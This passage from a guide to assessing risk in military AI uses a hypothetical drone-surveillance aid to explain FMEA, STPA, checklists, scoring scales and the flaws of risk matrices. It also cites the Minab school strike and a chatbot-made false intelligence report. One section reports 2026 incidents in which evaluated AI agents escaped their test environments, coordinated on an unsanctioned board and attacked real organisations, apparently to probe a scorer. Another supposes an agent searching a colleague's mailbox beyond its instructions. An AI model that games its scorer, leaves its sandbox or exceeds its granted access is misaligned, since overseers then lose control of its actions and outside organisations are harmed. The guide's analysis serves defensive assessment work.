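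Some failures come from the operator. The analyst may trust the aid too much, and she may also lose the skill to do the job without it. The drone assessment earlier gave the aid a moderate rating for availability on the assumption that the analyst could search the video herself when the boxes disappeared. After a year of looking only at boxes, she may do this slowly or badly, and the rating would then be too low even though the equipment hadn't changed. The working group recommends continuous training both with and without the system.

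Lastly, an agent may exceed its instructions. Suppose the report-writing model on the analyst's workstation can search files, and she asks it to complete a report that lacks a patrol's position. It might search a colleague's mailbox for the position. The model is still working on the task it received, and no enemy has hidden an instruction for it to follow. The analyst may not have told it that the mailbox was off limits, or it may have searched there even though she had. The image-recognition model cannot fail this way because it can only draw boxes.

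### Two military cases

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a US missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, though other counts differ. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the public account comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, chiefly at Bloomberg News.

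The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site. An intelligence analyst had noticed the change by 2019 but, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), entered a remark about it in a digital tool that had no link to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the record.

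Before the Minab school strike, planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and helps to rank targets. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the site, but they started from the same wrong label, and their confidence in it stayed high. US Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team looked at the site. Some personnel expected Maven to notice outdated information. Palantir says that finding deficiencies in the intelligence is not its responsibility, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* gives a fuller reconstruction.

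People disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. Bloomberg's sources say the investigators named over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who blame the people who compiled the target list. He adds that software could have spotted the new walls by comparing satellite images, though reviewers would normally have asked for that comparison only after noticing something odd.

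The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People wrote the wrong label and failed to correct it, and some seem to have assumed the software would catch such errors. Before the war, an assessor could have asked who or what was responsible for noticing an out-of-date record. The users and the supplier would apparently have given different answers. Palantir has since developed functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

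Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). This figure does not measure what went wrong at Minab, because recognising an object in an image is a different task from noticing that a database entry is old. But it should have discouraged anyone from relying on Maven to catch mistakes.

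In the other case, an American analyst asked a chatbot in spring 2026 to assess intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Israel National News relays CNN's account in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, which led officials to believe that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

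That second use of AI deserves as much attention as the original error. Readers can recognise a chatbot's answer as something to check, but the same answer formatted as an intelligence report looks as if trained people have written and checked it. The drone unit's report-writing model creates this risk too. The Daily Beast also reports, in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no common standards for verifying their output. A Pentagon official declined to discuss the episode but told the outlet that the department remains committed to rigorous verification.

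Three US senators have asked inspectors general to investigate both cases. Gulf News notes in *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Assessors can use the cases to identify what kinds of failure to look for, but not to estimate how often such failures happen.

### Agents that left their tests

The 2026 cases in which agents reached real systems without authorisation involved AI companies, and none of the agents was a defence system. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes how the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

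METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents apparently attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, a badly specified goal contributed, because the agents pursued the score while the developers wanted to measure hacking skill.

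Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that one of the models, Mythos 5, had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In another case that year, an AI company's agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

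After these cases, an assessor has to take seriously the possibility that an agent might break into a real organisation with no enemy directing it. She should also be slow to accept an assurance that the test environment is isolated. Somebody has to try to get out of it, and somebody else has to check that the set-up matches the plan. The dates of the Hugging Face attack suggest that an agent's owner may trace the damage to the agent only after the victim has gone public. A defence organisation therefore needs its own record of what its agents do, and a way of stopping them that does not depend on their cooperation.

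She cannot work out a likelihood from these few cases without knowing how many agents ran without incident, and under what conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also working on a hacking task, whereas the report-writing model's task is to summarise video. Controlled tests can measure how often a particular model leaves its scope, but the results describe only that model in the set-up tested.

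Still, military language models may be similar to commercial ones. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Maven used Anthropic's Claude, and a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". For any tool built on a commercial model, the assessor should find out which model it uses, then compare the tool's permissions with those of the agents that caused trouble. A version of Claude that can only return text to an analyst poses much less of this risk than one that can run code on a network.

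### Failure mode and effects analysis

A team can know what causes unintended behaviour without having checked its own system for those causes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, which surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from six of the projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The other four projects may also have had risks, and their teams may not have looked for them. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to estimate a percentage for the whole department.

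Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method that American military engineers introduced in the 1940s. The team lists the parts of the system and asks of each one how it could fail, what would follow, and whether anybody would notice. For the drone aid, a few rows might look like this:

| Part | How it could fail | What would follow | Would the analyst notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Condensation forms on the lens | The aid misses vehicles | Yes, because the video is blurred |
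| Brightness adjustment | An update leaves a wrong setting | The aid misses vehicles at dusk | Probably not, if the video looks normal to her |
| Model | It gives a haystack a high score | She reports a vehicle that isn't there | Only if she zooms in |
| Radio link | It repeats old frames | She reports on the road as it was a minute ago | Only if the frames carry a clock |

The last column is often the most useful. Condensation is a nuisance, but the analyst can see it and discount the boxes. Repeated frames are worse because the picture looks good. A running clock in the corner of the image would expose them and costs almost nothing. The European Defence Agency's guideline has an entry for faults in which hardware or networks repeat, delay or corrupt data.

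FMEA works best on parts that fail in a few known ways, such as a bearing, which wears, cracks or seizes. The model may fail on haystacks, greenhouses, the shadows of water towers and many other things, and Kapusta and colleagues warn that small changes in an input can produce chaotic changes in the output. A row for "misses a vehicle" would be true but nearly useless, and the team could never finish a table with a row for every possible scene. The team can instead group scenes by cause of failure, such as low contrast or partial cover, and have testers find out which groups matter.

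The method also examines failures one at a time, so it tends to miss accidents in which every part works. According to the published account of Minab, the analyst's tool stored the remark, the database kept its existing entry, and Maven combined the data it received. A part-by-part review could have passed all three. The problem was a missing connection between two of them, along with what people assumed about Maven.

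### System-theoretic process analysis

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in response to accidents of that kind. It treats an accident as a control problem, in which somebody or something took an action that was unsafe in the circumstances or failed to take one that was needed. The team works in four steps.

1. State the losses to prevent, and the conditions that could lead to them.
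2. Draw who controls what, and what information each controller gets back.
3. For each control action, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might take the unsafe action anyway.

For the drone aid, the loss is a patrol driving into a hostile vehicle. In the drawing, the commander directs the patrol, the analyst informs the commander, and the aid informs the analyst. The aid controls nothing, so the team examines what people do with its information. The analyst reports that a road is clear, and the commander sends the patrol down it. STPA lists four standard ways an action can be unsafe, and the team checks the analyst's report against each.

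| Type of unsafe action | The analyst's report that the road is clear |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | She sends no report, and the patrol waits in an exposed place |
| Given when it is unsafe | She reports a clear road, but a truck is standing there without a box |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The report arrives after a truck has driven onto the road |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The road stays marked as clear on the commander's map an hour after she last looked |

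In the last step, the team asks why the analyst might report a clear road when a truck is there. The aid may have missed the truck, and she may have stopped watching the unmarked video. The model may also have crashed. Over an empty road, the screen looks the same whether the model has crashed or found nothing. The moderate availability rating depended on her knowing at once if the boxes stopped appearing, as she would over a busy town but not over an empty road. A small light that blinks whenever the model finishes a frame would let her tell the difference. FMEA could also have found this problem, but only if somebody had thought to ask what the screen shows when the model crashes.

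The entry about the commander's map involves no fault in the aid. The report was correct when the analyst sent it, but it then went out of date. This is uncomfortably close to Minab, where a label remained after it had stopped being correct. An STPA team drawing the targeting process would have had to show how news of a changed site gets back to the database, and might have found that there was no route. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a team that mistakenly believed the two systems were connected would have drawn the connection and missed the gap.

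STPA's main weakness is that it depends on the drawing of the system, and people tend to draw the official procedure, in which the analyst checks the unmarked video every few minutes. Someone has to sit with the analyst through a night shift and draw what she really does. STPA also treats the model as a box that may give wrong information, so it won't reveal that the model confuses haystacks with trucks. It can produce many scenarios and has no way of telling which are likely.

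### Checklists

A checklist is quicker and easier to use than either method. It also passes on lessons from earlier projects, so a team that has never had a problem with leakage will at least be prompted to consider it. But a checklist can miss anything its writers did not think of, and a hurried team can answer every item without learning much.

Several checklists together can still miss a risk. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security testers look for familiar software weaknesses but never try altered images. A safety board then confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable, without considering that an altered image could make it move dangerously. The robot passes both reviews. The proposed remedy resembles MOD's safety case, a single argument that draws on all the evidence. That should help, provided that someone who understands both security and safety reads it.

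The European Defence Agency's guideline, dated 9 May 2025, is among the more detailed checklists for defence AI. It has 19 entries. Six concern system design and the choice of data, seven concern training and validation, and four concern use in service. The remaining two, on control over datasets and loss of skills, are classed separately as sociotechnical risks. Nearly every entry lists the damage the risk could do, the relevant metrics and the mitigations. The working group sorts the mitigations into 16 classes.

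The entry on drift is typical. The damage is that the system gradually stops recognising objects or begins to misidentify new ones. The metrics are explainability, maintainability, reliability and robustness, and the mitigations are to monitor the model in service and to retrain or update it. The assessor of the drone aid can add to her own list that the aid will miss more vehicles as autumn comes, and that the unit needs to check a sample of video by hand each month to detect this.

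She will have to add a good deal herself. The metrics are names of qualities, without target figures. The only metric for loss of skills is transparency, which does not show whether an analyst can still work unaided. A better test would be to switch the boxes off for an hour and count the vehicles the analyst finds. The arrangement by phase can also mislead. Evasion attacks appear under system development, although enemies carry them out against finished systems, so a unit that read only the deployment entries would miss them. There is also no entry for agents that exceed their instructions.

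The guideline's main limitation is that it gives no scores for likelihood or severity. The working group acknowledges in its introduction that safety work needs levels of risk based on both, but its list includes a poor choice of model design and a poisoned dataset without showing which deserves attention first. This is a reasonable limit for a document that covers every kind of defence AI, since the same failure may be trivial in a stores database and lethal in a targeting system. A project team that has worked through all 19 entries still has to assess how likely and how severe each risk is.

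MOD starts from something much shorter. The second part of its directive on dependable AI opens the assessment with five questions, which a training card made with Dstl, *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*, reproduces:

1. What are you trying to achieve?
2. Why are you using AI?
3. Who might be affected, and how?
4. Where is the capability likely to be used?
5. How might the system fail, and what would the likely consequences be?

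Teams need not answer everything at once. They record what they know in an evidence log and add to it during the project, starting as early as the discovery phase if they follow the card's advice. The card's response to the objection that urgent projects have no time for this is that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage".

The first four questions can expose failures too. A team that writes under the fourth that the drone will fly in winter may notice that the supplier filmed in summer. The fifth covers the unintended consequences of human or technical failures, the people they would affect, how someone might misuse the system, and the likely effect of not using it. Misuse can come from within the organisation. For example, a commander who treats the boxes as a list of targets would be using the aid for a purpose it was not designed or tested for.

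Risk assessments often omit what is lost by not using a system, because they begin with the system and list what is wrong with it. The card recommends looking first at the risks of the activity itself, with or without AI. Similarly, the Military Aviation Authority suggests that where AI supplements or replaces an existing method, including human judgement, it may be enough to show that the new arrangement does at least as well overall, provided the old performance targets are still acceptable.

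Suppose, with invented figures, that the analyst finds 70 of every 100 vehicles without the aid, and 90 with it if she also keeps watching the unmarked video. If she looks only at the boxes, she finds just the 75 that the aid detects. She loses most of the benefit through over-trust, but still finds five more vehicles than she would without the aid. In haze, the aid detects only 55, while she could find 65 by eye, so trusting the boxes is worse than having no aid. The unit should therefore switch the aid off in haze, as long as she has kept the skill to manage without it.

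## Scoring and ranking the risks

The assessor now has a list of attacks and a list of failures, and she cannot deal with all of them. The usual way to rank them is to rate how likely each one is and how bad it would be, then combine the two ratings. American defence organisations can draw on three published scales, one from safety engineering, one from cyber security and one written for AI. Words such as "low" and "likely" mean different things on each scale, so she has to record which one a rating came from.

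### Severity and probability

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety, dates from 2012. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), adds changes from a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in a Pentagon briefing, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, that a working group has found 62 gaps in the standard and may recommend a new edition.

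The standard has four categories of severity. Environmental damage also counts, but injury and money are the easiest to apply:

| Category | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
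| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

One death is rated catastrophic, and so are forty deaths or the loss of a $10 million aircraft. If the drone aid misses a hostile vehicle and a patrol drives into it, the rating is catastrophic however many soldiers are in the patrol.

Probability has five levels, plus a sixth, "eliminated", for hazards that the designers have removed. Where a team has figures, an event is frequent if its chance over the life of an item is at least one in 10, probable down to one in 100, occasional down to one in 1,000, remote down to one in a million, and improbable below that. The remote band spans a factor of 1,000, while the probable and occasional bands each span a factor of 10. According to conference slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the committee that chose these numbers had too few levels to make every step a factor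 of 10, and one in a million, a figure from the munitions world, seemed unapproachable.

A risk's likelihood rating also depends on whether a team is counting one item or the whole fleet. If each drone has a 0.09% chance of a certain accident during its life, the accident counts as remote for a single drone. With 200 drones, the chance of at least one such accident is about 16%, which counts as frequent for the fleet.

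A matrix then combines the two ratings into high, serious, medium or low risk. For example, a catastrophic outcome with a remote likelihood is a serious risk, and a negligible outcome that occurs frequently is a medium one. Organisations may adapt the matrix with formal approval, but their labels are then no longer comparable with those of other organisations. The US Air Force relabels the standard's "serious" risks as "medium" at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre.

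### Software by degree of autonomy

Past failures are a less useful guide to risk for software than for mechanical parts such as bearings. A software fault appears whenever the conditions that trigger it recur, and according to the standard, teams cannot estimate its probability from historical data. They therefore replace probability with a *software control category*, where "control" means the software's command over equipment, not a safeguard.

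| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Commands hazardous equipment, and nobody can step in to prevent an accident |
| Semi-autonomous | Commands it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or supplies critical information alongside independent backups |
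| Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but no accident follows if the operator takes no action |
| No safety impact | Has no part in safety |

The category and the severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which determines how thoroughly the team must examine the software. If the worst outcome is catastrophic, software in the top two categories gets a 1, redundant software a 2, and influential software a 3.

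The drone aid doesn't steer anything, so its supplier could argue that it counts as influential. But if commanders start using it to warn moving convoys, the analyst must act on a box at once. The aid then looks semi-autonomous, and its index changes from 3 to 1.

At index 3, the team analyses the software's requirements and architecture and carries out in-depth safety tests. Index 1 adds analysis of the detailed design and code. This helps less with a trained model than with conventional software, because the model's code mostly describes how to multiply numbers. The important behaviour comes from the parameters, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them whether the model can find trucks in snow.

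### Rating an attacker

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote with defence and intelligence officials, has separate scales for an attacker's capability, intent and targeting. Each has five levels, with optional scores of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. Three of the levels show the range:

| | Very low (0) | Moderate (5) | Very high (10) |
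|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very limited resources and expertise | Enough of both for several successful attacks | Able to create openings for continuous, coordinated attacks |
| Intent | Disrupts or defaces systems and does not mind being noticed | Steals or alters critical information from a foothold, and tries to avoid detection | Wants to cripple a core mission from inside the network |
| Targeting | May have no particular target | Picks valuable organisations from public information | Uses reconnaissance to pursue particular people, functions or suppliers |

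Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart point out in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* that many adversaries show a mixture of levels, which organisations handle differently. Suppose an enemy unit scores 2 for capability, 5 for intent and 10 for targeting. An organisation that averages the scores would prepare for a threat close to moderate, while one that uses the highest score would prepare for a very high threat. NIST leaves the choice to the assessor, who should write down the rule before seeing the results.

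The intent scale also fits painted trucks poorly. Its top three levels all describe an enemy who has, or wants, a presence in the defender's network. A commander who paints his trucks may badly want to cripple the army's surveillance, but he has no such presence, so a literal reading of the scale would rank his intent near the bottom.

NIST gives frequencies for its likelihood levels for accidents. "Low" means less than once a year but more than once in ten years, "moderate" means one to ten times a year, and "very high" means more than a hundred times a year. For attacks, it uses only phrases such as "somewhat likely", and it states that the result is a score based on evidence and judgement, not a strict probability.

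The next table combines the likelihood that an event occurs with the likelihood that the event then does harm, and the result can be higher than the likelihood of the event itself. For example, a fault that occurs once in five years is rated "low", but if it is almost certain to do harm, the combined likelihood is "moderate". A fault can't cause harm more often than it happens, so anyone who reads "moderate" in the finished register as one to ten times a year will overestimate this risk at least fivefold.

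### The Pentagon's AI guide on risk

The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR) is voluntary, and its questions are not a pass-or-fail test. It groups risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. The team scores every risk using a matrix of four probabilities and four consequences.

The probability bands are 0–20%, 21–50%, 51–80% and 81–100%, and the consequences run from minor to extreme. In DAGR's example, a likely risk with extreme consequences scores 12, and a control that makes it very unlikely reduces the score to 4. These scores are consistent with multiplying a probability rank by a consequence rank, each from 1 to 4. The team adds up the scores under each heading, chooses controls, and scores everything again to find the residual risk.

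Decision-makers set their own limits. One example in DAGR would accept a system if every risk scores below 6, there is no risk of human or environmental harm, and the scores under each heading total less than 30. Few systems used near fighting could meet the second condition. If the scores do come from multiplication, the first condition can be too lenient or too strict. A 19% chance of an extreme financial loss would score 4 and pass, while a 51% chance of a modest loss would score 6 and fail.

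The percentages also lack a time period. Haze might interfere with the drone aid on one flight in twenty, which is very unlikely for a single flight but almost certain over a year. Because the scores are added together, a team that splits "haze" into "haze at dawn" and "haze at dusk" can double haze's contribution to the total even though the risk is the same.

DAGR does deal with dependence between AI systems, which the older scales were not written for. Suppose the aid has a residual operational total of 8, and the report-writing model that reads its marked video has a total of 6. If the team judges the dependence to be 50%, it adds half of 8 to 6, giving the report-writing model a total of 10. This reminds the team that the second system inherits errors from the first. But the percentage has no agreed meaning, so two teams could easily choose 20% and 80% for the same pair of systems.

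It is unclear whether anyone still uses DAGR. According to *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the Pentagon planned to work with NIST in the 2024 financial year to expand it into a full risk framework. In February 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) was still offering the toolkit that contains DAGR. That office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

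ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes will continue. However, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office has removed basic details about its priorities and structure from its website. This does not amount to withdrawing DAGR, but a voluntary guide can stay online for years without anyone applying it. An assessor who wants to use it should keep a copy and ask whether the people who will read her scores recognise them.

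### A register for the drone aid

A risk register records each risk with its owner and controls, so that somebody is responsible for it after the meeting ends. This one has two attacks, two access risks and two unintended behaviours:

| Risk | Owner | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Painted trucks: the enemy uses a pattern designed on the public base model | Unit commander | The analyst watches the unmarked video at set intervals |
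| Poisoned labels: a labeller teaches the model to ignore trucks with an orange cross | Supplier's data manager | A second person checks random labels |
| Stolen password: an intruder copies the model, and the enemy designs a better pattern | Supplier's security manager | Engineers need a physical key to sign in |
| Leaked flights: an employee takes video that shows which roads the army watches | Unit security officer | The server limits downloads |
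| Haze: the aid misses vehicles that it would find in clear weather | System owner | The software warns of low contrast |
| Silent crash: the model stops, and the analyst takes the lack of boxes for an empty road | Developer | A light blinks after each processed frame |

The first and third risks both result in trucks painted with patterns. To avoid counting the same losses twice, the register lists patterns designed using the public model under the first risk and patterns designed using a stolen copy under the third.

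All the figures below are invented and describe the risks with the controls in place. The likelihood ranks are 1 for less than 0.01 times a year, 2 for up to 0.1, 3 for up to once and 4 for anything more frequent. The loss ranks use the monetary thresholds in *MIL-STD-882E* and run from 1 for negligible to 4 for catastrophic. The matrix score is the likelihood rank multiplied by the loss rank, and the expected loss is the frequency multiplied by the loss.

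| Risk | Times a year | Loss each time ($ million) | Matrix score | Expected loss a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted trucks | 0.5 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1.50 |
| Leaked flights | 0.11 | 1.1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.12 |
| Poisoned labels | 0.02 | 30 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0.60 |
| Silent crash | 1.5 | 0.2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.30 |
| Stolen password | 0.09 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.81 |
| Haze | 20 | 0.08 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1.60 |

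The order by expected loss is haze, painted trucks, stolen password, poisoned labels, silent crash and leaked flights. Haze moves from last place to first, and leaked flights drops from joint first to last.

A drawback of expected loss is that the organisation must put a money value on death and injury. Governments do this when they decide which roads to make safer, but a commander may not accept it for his soldiers. In that case, the assessor can record expected deaths and expected cost in separate columns. This will produce two rankings, and someone will have to choose between them openly.

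### How a matrix reverses the order

The matrix's clearest error is to rank the leaked flights above the stolen password, even though their expected loss is $0.12 million a year against $0.81 million. Both losses lie between $1 million and $10 million, so they get the same rank, although the loss from the stolen password is about eight times larger. The frequencies are nearly equal, but the leaked flights get a higher rank because their frequency of 0.11 a year is just above the line at 0.1, while the stolen password's 0.09 is just below it.

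This can happen with NIST's accident scale as well as with home-made bands, because NIST's scale also has a boundary at once in ten years. If two accidents with these frequencies are certain to do harm, and a team rates both impacts as moderate or both as high, NIST's tables rate the smaller risk as moderate and the larger one as low.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two. Users also have to interpret words such as "serious", and two careful people may interpret them differently.

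Cox found that some risk matrices do worse than chance. Suppose a matrix has likelihood and severity scales that both run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and that the two values always add up to 0.75, so worse events are rarer. A risk with 0.375 on both scales gets the lowest rating, though the product of its likelihood and severity is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 gets a middle rating, though its product is only 0.065. In this example, every risk with the lowest rating has a larger product than every risk with a middle rating, so the matrix always ranks such pairs in the wrong order and ranking them at random would be better.

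Severe risks are often less likely than minor ones, although the relationship is not exact in practice. In the drone register, for example, haze is more likely than poisoned labels but less severe.

Defenders of matrices reply that the inputs are usually too rough for a finer method, and that a calculation to two decimal places would only hide this. They also value the discussion, because an engineer, a lawyer and a commander can argue for an hour over which coloured square a risk belongs in, whereas few of them will question a formula.

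Some of the errors also come from poor design. Levine's *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one below. With tenfold bands, adding the ranks tracks expected loss better than multiplying them. If the drone register gets a fifth likelihood rank for events that happen ten or more times a year, five of its six risks tie with a sum of 6, which is partly why the new matrix makes fewer mistakes. The stolen password has a sum of 5, which is still wrong.

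Risk matrices do help people discuss risks, as their defenders say, but this does not justify ranking risks by cell. An assessor who knows enough to say that haze occurs more than ten times a year can usually also estimate a number, such as 20, and multiplying frequency by severity takes no longer than finding the cell. Duijm, in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015), proposes plotting each risk on continuous scales instead. This keeps the picture that people find useful and shows how close each risk is to a boundary.

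### When the opponent chooses

Unlike haze, an enemy can target the flights the unit is least prepared for, and this causes a deeper problem than the width of the bands. Cox made this point in another 2008 paper, on the common formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to estimate the risk of terrorist attacks. The likelihood of an attack depends partly on what the attacker knows about the defences, so an assessor can't estimate that likelihood first and then choose the defences as if it were fixed.

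NIST calls one form of this "threat shifting", in which an adversary changes his plans to avoid a safeguard. Suppose that an enemy wants a copy of the aid's model and can get it by breaking into the supplier's network or by bringing down a drone. Success through the network would cost the defender $8 million, because nobody would notice. Success through a drone would cost $6 million, because the supplier would know to retrain the model. Either attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the expected loss is $4 million per attempt on the network and $3 million per attempt on a drone. All three recorded attempts went through the supplier.

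The unit can afford one improvement. Better security at the supplier would cut the chance of a successful attack through the supplier to 20% and the expected loss from $4 million to $1.6 million, an apparent saving of $2.4 million. But an enemy who learns of the change will attack the drone instead, where the expected loss is still $3 million, so the real saving is $1 million. The next improvement should protect the drone's hardware, although the record contains no attack on it.

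This reasoning assumes that the enemy knows the defences and wants to do as much damage as possible. The enemy may not know them, or may have skilled intruders but nobody who can read a damaged circuit board. The saving therefore lies between $1 million, if the enemy switches to another method of attack at once, and $2.4 million, if the enemy never switches. An assessor should report both figures, and the NIST scales can help in judging which is closer to the likely saving. High scores for capability and targeting indicate that a switch is more likely.

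A record with no attacks may mean only that the controls have deterred attackers, or that nobody noticed an attack. A peacetime record is also a poor guide to war, when the enemy has a new reason to try deception, such as painting its trucks to fool the system. It is often better to estimate separately how likely an attempt is under stated conditions and how likely it is to succeed. Tests can inform the estimate of success, but the likelihood of an attempt remains a judgement about people.

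### Alternatives to the matrix

The Open Group's *O-RT Standard* defines information risk by the frequency and size of future losses, and it also splits the frequency into the number of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds. For the stolen password, three attempts a year with a 3% chance each give the register's figure of 0.09 successful attempts a year. If the engineers' physical keys prove weaker than expected, the assessor can raise the 3% without changing the number of attempts.

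The numbers for rare attacks usually come from experts. In structured elicitation, before hearing the others, each expert gives a range instead of a single guess. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a version in which experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser knows. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as they claim. This works well if the test questions resemble the real ones, because an expert who predicts phishing rates accurately may know little about sabotage in a labelling team.

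In a simulation, a computer draws a value from each range thousands of times and records the resulting losses. The register lists poisoned labels at 0.02 times a year, but suppose the experts are 90% sure that the frequency lies between 0.002 and 0.2, with the uncertainty following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The middle estimate of the yearly loss is still $0.6 million, but the average is about $1.6 million because the high values pull it up. Using only the middle estimate would therefore understate this risk by more than half. The average puts poisoned labels level with haze, and there is a 24% chance that the true figure is above haze's.

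Some experts find it easier to compare two risks than to put a number on either. In pairwise comparison, they judge which risk is worse in every possible pair, and a statistical model turns their answers into a ranking. The register's six risks make 15 pairs, but the 19 entries in the European Defence Agency's checklist would make 171. Comparing pairs can expose contradictions, as when someone ranks haze above poisoning, poisoning above leaks, and leaks above haze. Because the ranking is only relative, it does not show whether the top risk is large enough to justify any spending.

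Unlike the methods above, a Bayesian network shows how one risk affects another. It is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Suppose there is a 9% chance that the enemy has stolen the model this year. The enemy's painted pattern works 60% of the time if they have the model and 20% if they don't, so overall it works about 24% of the time. If the analyst then finds a working pattern on a truck, the chance that the model has been stolen rises from 9% to about 23%. That may justify searching the supplier's logs. The network requires many such probabilities, and most of them will be guesses.

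Attack trees don't need probabilities. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the branches show the ways to reach it. Suppose an attacker could obtain the model for $50,000 by stealing a password, $100,000 by bribing someone or $200,000 by capturing a drone. Requiring physical security keys for logging in might raise the cost of the password route to $300,000, which would make bribery the cheapest route. This method suits deliberate attackers because it shows which route they are likely to try next. But it covers only the routes that someone has drawn, and a state at war may not care which one is cheapest.

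| Method | What it needs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation | Several experts, and test questions with known answers | Ranges, and some evidence of whom to trust |
| Pairwise comparison | Patience, and a short list | An order, and a check for contradictions |
| Simulation | A range for every input | The spread of possible losses and the chance that the order is wrong |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities for each link between events | Dependence between risks, and revision after new evidence |
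| Attack tree | Knowledge of the enemy's possible routes and costs | His easiest route, and the next one after a fix |

A small project does not need all five methods. For the drone aid, the assessor could start with expected losses, ask the experts for ranges on the two or three risks whose ranking would affect spending, and draw an attack tree for theft of the model. The assessor needs none of these methods for haze, because the unit can count how often it occurs.

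### Published rankings

An assessor might want to compare her ranking with someone else's, but published rankings of defence AI risks that state a sample and a method are hard to find. The European Defence Agency's checklist, MITRE's ATLAS and the Government Accountability Office's survey of Pentagon projects do not include such a ranking.

DAGR comes closest to ranking the risks, with an order for dealing with them: data first, then infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and finally the operation of the model. The Department of Defense argues that teams cannot expect to reduce the later risks properly while earlier ones remain. It presents no survey or incident data to support this, and the order does not rank the risks by size.

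For the drone aid, this order would put poisoned labels and the lack of hazy footage first, and the stolen password third. The advice about data is sound, because securing passwords cannot repair a model that learned from bad labels. But if a supplier spent a year cleaning its labels before securing its engineers' accounts, the enemy could have a copy of the improved model by the time the work was finished.

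## Testing whether the estimates are right

Every number in the drone aid's register is still an estimate. Tests can replace some of these estimates with measurements, and the assessor should start with the ones that would change the ranking if they were wrong. All test results for the aid below are invented.

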